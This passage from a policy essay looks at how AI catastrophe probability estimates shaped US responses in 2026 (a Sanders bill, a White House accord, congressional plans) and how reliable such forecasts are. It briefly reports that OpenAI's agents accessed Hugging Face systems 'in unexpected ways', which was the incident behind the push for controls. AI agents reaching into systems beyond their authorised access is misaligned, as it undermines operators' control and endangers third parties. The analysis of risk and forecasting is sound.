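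Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that matched the catastrophe estimates much better. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Gladstone's 2024 plan also included a new agency and criminal penalties, though there is no evidence that Sanders drew on it. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path, which implies a much higher figure than Hubinger's.

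Sanders and Casar had announced their plan on 3 September, before the warnings, so the warnings could not have inspired it, though they could have won it support. The bill was still unlikely to pass when they presented the text later that month.

The attack cannot fully explain the urgency in Congress either, because it took place in July and most members showed little urgency until September. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have turned an incident at two technology companies into a question about everyone's survival. But Congress is usually away in August, so the week of the warnings was also one of the first in which members could respond together to the summer's events.

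Even if the warnings were decisive, the percentage may not have been. In his announcement, Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade, but he gave no probability. He also resigned, a sacrifice that survey respondents don't have to make. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, credits the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation with doing the most to build support in Congress. He doesn't mention Hubinger's estimate there, although he wants Congress to slow AI development and so had reason to praise a forecast that had helped.

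Hubinger's number gave journalists a short summary of an insider's opinion, and Sanger and Volz opened their report with "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization". A figure of 5% or 20% would probably have worked just as well for them. If so, the number helped draw attention to the warning, but its size had little effect on what anyone proposed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after Trump spoke of a hoax, the heads of the largest AI companies joined him at the White House to sign an accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, which the administration might later make binding. The same day, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order for the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super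 Intelligence", which forecasters use for the systems they fear most.

Trump followed this in October with a Super Intelligence Force, which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* linked to his meeting with the executives. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". On 3 December its members met the companies again to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

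| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls on how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, and such a specific detail is stronger evidence of the attack's influence than the timing is. Many of the people with high catastrophe estimates wanted a limit on how fast companies may develop AI, but the White House's summary of the meeting includes no such limit.

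The executives also had influence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking for slower development, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Trump could more easily have ignored Hubinger than several industry leaders at once, especially when he was relying on them to stay ahead of China. A voluntary accord let him respond to them without accepting the regulation he had just attacked. It also suited companies that preferred to choose their own auditors. The researchers' estimates may have encouraged Amodei to write, but he had raised similar concerns for years.

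### The new Congress

A guest on ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis* predicted that legislators would wait for the midterm elections to show how much voters cared about AI. Democrats won both houses in those elections on 3 November. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the results don't distinguish voters who feared a catastrophe from those who feared higher electricity bills.

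Within days AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for many bills on AI and data centres. AI also became an issue in Van Hollen's challenge to Schumer for Senate majority leader. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men on 19 November asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee on AI and said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

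Hickenlooper's letter is unusually direct evidence of how forecasts reach a legislator. He wrote that experts were warning of a growing risk of a catastrophic incident "in the short term" and gave this as one reason to act, but he mentioned no probability or date. He listed the warning after young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water, and told his colleagues that they had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election. The experts' warning probably helped put catastrophic risk among his concerns, but the electoral argument better explains the letter's timing.

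Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. He justified it by pointing to recent cyber disruptions and concerns about hacking (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer won the 1 December vote 38 to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. The result is weak evidence of senators' views on AI, because the two men agreed on most issues and the dispute was largely about whether the party needed a new leader.

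Republican support is possible on some points. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the select committee but told WFTV (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*) that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Cruz had been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI could make worse. These threats are narrower than the loss of control that Coxon and Hubinger described, and the government already has agencies that know how to test for them.

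Incidents also shaped the first demands on companies. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five leading developers to tell Congress about misalignment and safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Maria Cantwell, who was in line to lead the Commerce Committee, proposed enforceable standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. If companies comply, forecasters will have a count of incidents, which they now lack, and can use it to estimate how quickly incidents are becoming more common.

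Catastrophe estimates remained part of the public debate. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) repeated Amodei's earlier estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death. But the sense of urgency that week came partly from a security scandal, unrelated to forecasts, involving Nvidia's chief executive, Huang. Legislators still had no clear consensus on which proposals should become law.

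Trump can veto any bill Democrats pass. With 56 senators and about 250 representatives, Democrats voting together would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress could avoid a veto in some cases by adding AI measures to bills that Trump can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. Congress could also hold hearings and require employees to testify under oath.

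Wiblin expects that stronger measures would require another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He urges people to draft good legislation beforehand, because the days after such an event would leave little time to think. Forecasters could help by anticipating the kind of incident that might occur and having a suitable measure ready, which doesn't depend on persuading a president with a percentage. But an angry legislature could choose a simpler measure instead, and Wiblin expects the public debate to settle on a slogan such as "ban superintelligence".

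## Whether AI catastrophe probabilities can support policy

The politicians who dismissed the warnings of September 2026 mostly attacked the motives of the people behind them, and few asked where the 10% figure came from. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already examined that question in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that no available method gives a figure that a government should act on.

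### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to them. If the two announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without evidence. In a liberal democracy, the government's explanation should not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others, as restricting open releases of AI models would.

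A forecaster who estimates risk from past cases, as insurers do, must first choose a reference class, the set of cases to count. That choice might change an estimate of a driver's risk by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

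Even plentiful data may not support a reliable estimate of extinction risk if they cover only much smaller events. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span only three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times smaller.

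A forecaster with a reliable theory does not need past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how much rarer larger ones are. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much the brain uses. Even a correct answer would only help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

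That leaves subjective probabilities, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at calling elections carries over to AI extinction. They also argue that ordinary scores barely register errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Her average Brier score is worse by only ε³/3, where ε is her floor of 0.01. Chance variation in the scores (a variance of about 0.1) hides so small a gap until the number of questions reaches roughly

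N ≈ 0.1 / (ε³/3)² ≈ 10^12

or a trillion. With a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes more heavily, they would need about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

This goes too far, because an average score is a poor test of calibration at low probabilities. A more direct test would look only at events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If the forecaster were well calibrated, the chance that none of 300 such independent events happened would be only about 5% (0.99^300). A few hundred questions could therefore reveal that someone habitually gives a 1% chance to one-in-a-million risks. Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI is much harder to test, since the questions would be about other subjects, such as coups and bankruptcies.

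Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

They accept forecasts of AI's performance on meaningful tasks and of its economic effects. They favour policies that would help even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible, but reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase that risk.

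### The replies

The most basic reply is that any decision here assumes a probability. An official who rejects a measure acts as though the risk were below the measure's decision threshold. A government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible makes the same choices as one that is sure the risk is negligible. It would reject the hypothetical reporting rule described earlier, which even the forecaster who put the risk at 0.1% had reason to support. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly answer that an assumption implicit in a decision is not evidence, but this is equally true of the assumption behind doing nothing.

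Uncertainty also doesn't favour inaction. A reader commenting on the essay asked how its authors could call forecasts unreliable and still be confident that restrictions would raise the risk, and suggested that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. The essay's answer depends on placing the burden of proof on the government, which protects the companies that a rule would restrict. But people whom an AI system might kill could equally ask the company to justify exposing them to it. If only the government has to give reasons, companies gain an advantage by acting first.

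Defenders of forecasting can also point to near-term questions whose answers would be evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters put that chance at 10% and 0.1%. They agree that the chance of an AI-run attack on a power grid within three years is 80% if the world is heading for catastrophe and 5% if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, an attack would raise their estimates to 64% and 1.6%, and three years without one would lower them to 2.3% and 0.02%. The two forecasters would still be far apart after either result, and they might not agree on the 80% and 5% either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that runs forecasting tournaments, which traced many disagreements about AI risk to worldviews that go well beyond AI.

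### What the surveys and tournaments found

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the chance of various disasters and trying to persuade one another, and were paid if they succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind but use its results to criticize it. Few participants changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them answered 1% or less.

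AI Impacts' 2023 survey reached far more people, but the researchers answered without any debate. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. An official could therefore be told that "the average researcher" says 5% or 16%, and both would be defensible. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have faulted the survey because people who chose not to answer may hold different views. Asking chatbots would hide the disagreement, since the middle 90% of the language models Kauk tested gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%.

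*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise, run by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland. The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The exercise covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

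The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that these averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and should not be combined. If 18 risks of 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the experts never estimated that total and the risks probably overlap.

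| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |

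Much of the difference in the table comes from the questions. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe short of extinction required about 800 million deaths, and its participants gave AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing one by 2030. The Delphi definition is far broader and places a million deaths and $100 billion on the same level, which would value a life at $100,000. An official who wants to use the 21.5% in a cost-benefit calculation therefore can't tell how large a loss to multiply it by.

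Unlike most surveys, the Delphi study provides an estimate of r, the quantity that officials most need. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to answer again on the assumption that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, which implies that these efforts would remove about 44% of the risk. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts undefined, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Officials therefore cannot tell from the estimate which policies to adopt or what they would cost.

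The other half of the comparison, business as usual, is also unclear. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids without considering human action, whereas AI exists only because of human action. Companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons, so it is hard to separate ordinary development from risk reduction.

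Caveats like these are easily lost. The Australian trade publication IDM reported that the panel had found "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years. It repeated the claim that a 10% chance would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, but omitted the warning that the figures were uncalibrated beliefs.

### Wording and the choice of expert

How people are asked to express a probability can affect the result even more than who is asked. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

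titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Lightning strikes may have pulled the answers down. But percentages may have pulled them up, because people rarely use a percentage below 1. A person who wants to sound modest may also say 5% about something she knows nothing about, although ignorance is no reason to think an event that likely. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The respondents were members of the public, and specialists might be steadier, but an official should ask how anyone who offers a figure arrived at it and whether they would give the same answer as odds.

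Another problem is which experts to ask. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no forecasting record, while superforecasters have a record but know less about AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that experts may worry most about their own specialities. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more if they had to trust anyone, because earlier research found that specialists forecast worse than trained forecasters.

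Events since 2022 weaken that advice. The tournament also included near-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported some of the results in 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

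The researchers' own surveys also suggest that their earlier dates were too late. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some of this change was a reasonable response to ChatGPT and similar systems. But a calibrated group should be surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress, and most large surprises about AI since 2020 have been about progress that was faster than expected. The longer record is also poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

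If a superforecaster's low estimate of the danger rested partly on an expectation of slow progress, she now has a reason to raise it. But errors about the pace of AI progress don't show that either group has underestimated the danger, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

### Belief and Plausibility

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a probability at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates randomness from ignorance. Randomness determines which side of a rolled die comes up, while ignorance means not knowing what is on the sides. Suppose a player has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides must have a star. Judging only by the sides she has seen, she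 would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three.

Lohn uses an established branch of mathematics, Dempster-Shafer theory, to keep these answers apart. An expert divides her judgment into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Belief measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things:

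| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert who gives the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] puts the risk of catastrophe at one in four and claims to know everything relevant. More research would not change her mind, so an official who trusts her should decide now. An expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. New evidence could move that estimate almost anywhere, so an official who hears it should be much more willing to pay for research and testing.

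The official can't tell from the triplets alone whether to adopt a costly measure in the meantime. The invented licensing scheme was worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe was above 2%. For the expert who claims full knowledge, all three measures are above 2%. For the ignorant expert, Belief is far below it and Plausibility far above it, and the theory doesn't determine which to use. The 25% also depends on how one treats ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out, so it would give a probability of 100% for an expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999], who has a trace of evidence for catastrophe and none against. If one instead splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives about 50% rather than 25%.

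Plausibility also can't justify action by itself. Lohn expects that high values might motivate more aggressive policy, but Plausibility is high for anything that nobody has gathered evidence against, which could include the alien landing.

Analysts who combine experts' estimates face further choices. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. The combined result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will occur, and on how the analyst handles contradictions between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

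| The experts' remaining confidence | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two opinions can therefore support a Belief of 3% or 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful in a field where most people have read the same papers. Lohn offers another method for experts who share evidence. He acknowledges that having several techniques that give different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. He adds that experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability because they have had less practice.

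Lohn advises officials to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. This requires none of the mathematics, and it could reveal what a dispute is about. In one Forecasting Research Institute study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with the same Belief of 0.0005, if the sceptics have much more evidence against a catastrophe. The groups' written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle whether they did.

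### Scenarios, conditional questions and triggers

Sarma and colleagues apply RAND's approach for dealing with deep uncertainty to AI forecasts. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, then plan a response to each. Governments could do the same for AI, including for a future where it advances very quickly.

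This approach works well for preparations that are useful in most futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such measures, but they differ from Sarma and colleagues on security. Sarma and colleagues would have governments assume that dangerous capabilities will arrive early, because building a testing programme too soon is a much smaller loss than facing such a capability without one. That argument is persuasive for testing, which is inexpensive, but it does not extend to a halt to AI development, which would cost so much that the probability matters again.

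Scenarios can mislead just as numbers can. Calling a future plausible is a rough judgment of its probability, so planners who disagree about the probability will also disagree about which futures are plausible. Far more futures are plausible than any agency can prepare for, so whoever picks the final four or five has great influence over the budget. An agency that then divides its money equally among them gives them equal weight without defending that choice. A vivid scenario can also lead planners to neglect similar ones, as pandemic influenza did in Britain before COVID-19. AI scenarios also involve more guesswork than military ones, because military planners know the geography of Taiwan and most of the weapons on both sides, while AI scenario writers have to invent the technology itself.

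Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a risk would change under different policies. A forecaster who gives a 4% chance of a catastrophe without mandatory audits and 3% with them has estimated that audits remove a quarter of the risk, which an official can use directly. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other forecast.

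The condition also needs careful wording. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe "if Congress passes a strict AI law by 2028". She may think that Congress would pass such a law only after a terrible accident, and that such an accident would mean the technology was more dangerous than it had seemed. She could then give a higher chance of catastrophe with the law than without it, even if she believes the law would save lives. The question should be how the law would change the chance of catastrophe if Congress passed it in otherwise identical circumstances.

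A trigger is a development, chosen in advance, that makes officials reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans based on slow progress. Different policies need different triggers. Triggers for safety rules should be based on what a model can do before its release, while governments can wait for signs in the labour market before helping displaced workers, if they have already built the programmes to do so.

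Both examples would be hard to observe. METR's tests were already unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, far short of several weeks. The companies hold the best data on how much research AI systems do, and they may not want to report a figure that brings regulation closer. A government that wants such a trigger would first have to pay for longer tests or require the companies to share their records.

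Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Yet a trigger that only requires reassessment is easy to ignore, since an administration can reassess and then change nothing. A government could reduce this problem, while remaining free to choose its response, by committing to publish a decision with reasons within a fixed time after the trigger.

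Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report, and researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Readers can still judge its proposals on their merits, but the report is weak evidence of what independent experts think, because the models were trained on the same literature that it reviews.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about AI can change what companies and governments do, unlike an astronomer's forecast of an asteroid's path, which has no effect on the asteroid. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The industry adopted it as a schedule, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so. Moore called it more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

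Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon may work in the same way, by attracting money and talented people that bring the date forward. Investors may see an early date as good news even if a researcher published it to alarm regulators. Forecasts of slow progress can lower investment or make officials complacent. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies may reinforce one another's errors because they share social networks and incentives.

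Publishing a forecast of catastrophe can make the forecast wrong by prompting a policy that lowers the risk. In a hypothetical case, the risk is 20% without a certain law and 5% with it, and the government will pass the law only if forecasters put the risk above 10%. If they say 20%, the law passes and the risk falls to 5%. If they say 5%, the law fails and the risk is 20%. No single number they published would be correct, however much they knew. To be accurate, they would have to give both numbers, 20% without the law and 5% with it.

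Publishing the pair would also protect forecasters from being wrongly accused of raising a false alarm after a law prevents the harm they predicted. It would not solve the problem of acceleration, because investors react to dates whether or not a policy accompanies them. A forecaster who wants to warn officials about a dangerous capability without advertising it could brief them privately, as someone did before the release of Mythos. But then outsiders could not check the forecast, and people restricted by a resulting rule could not examine the reasons for it.
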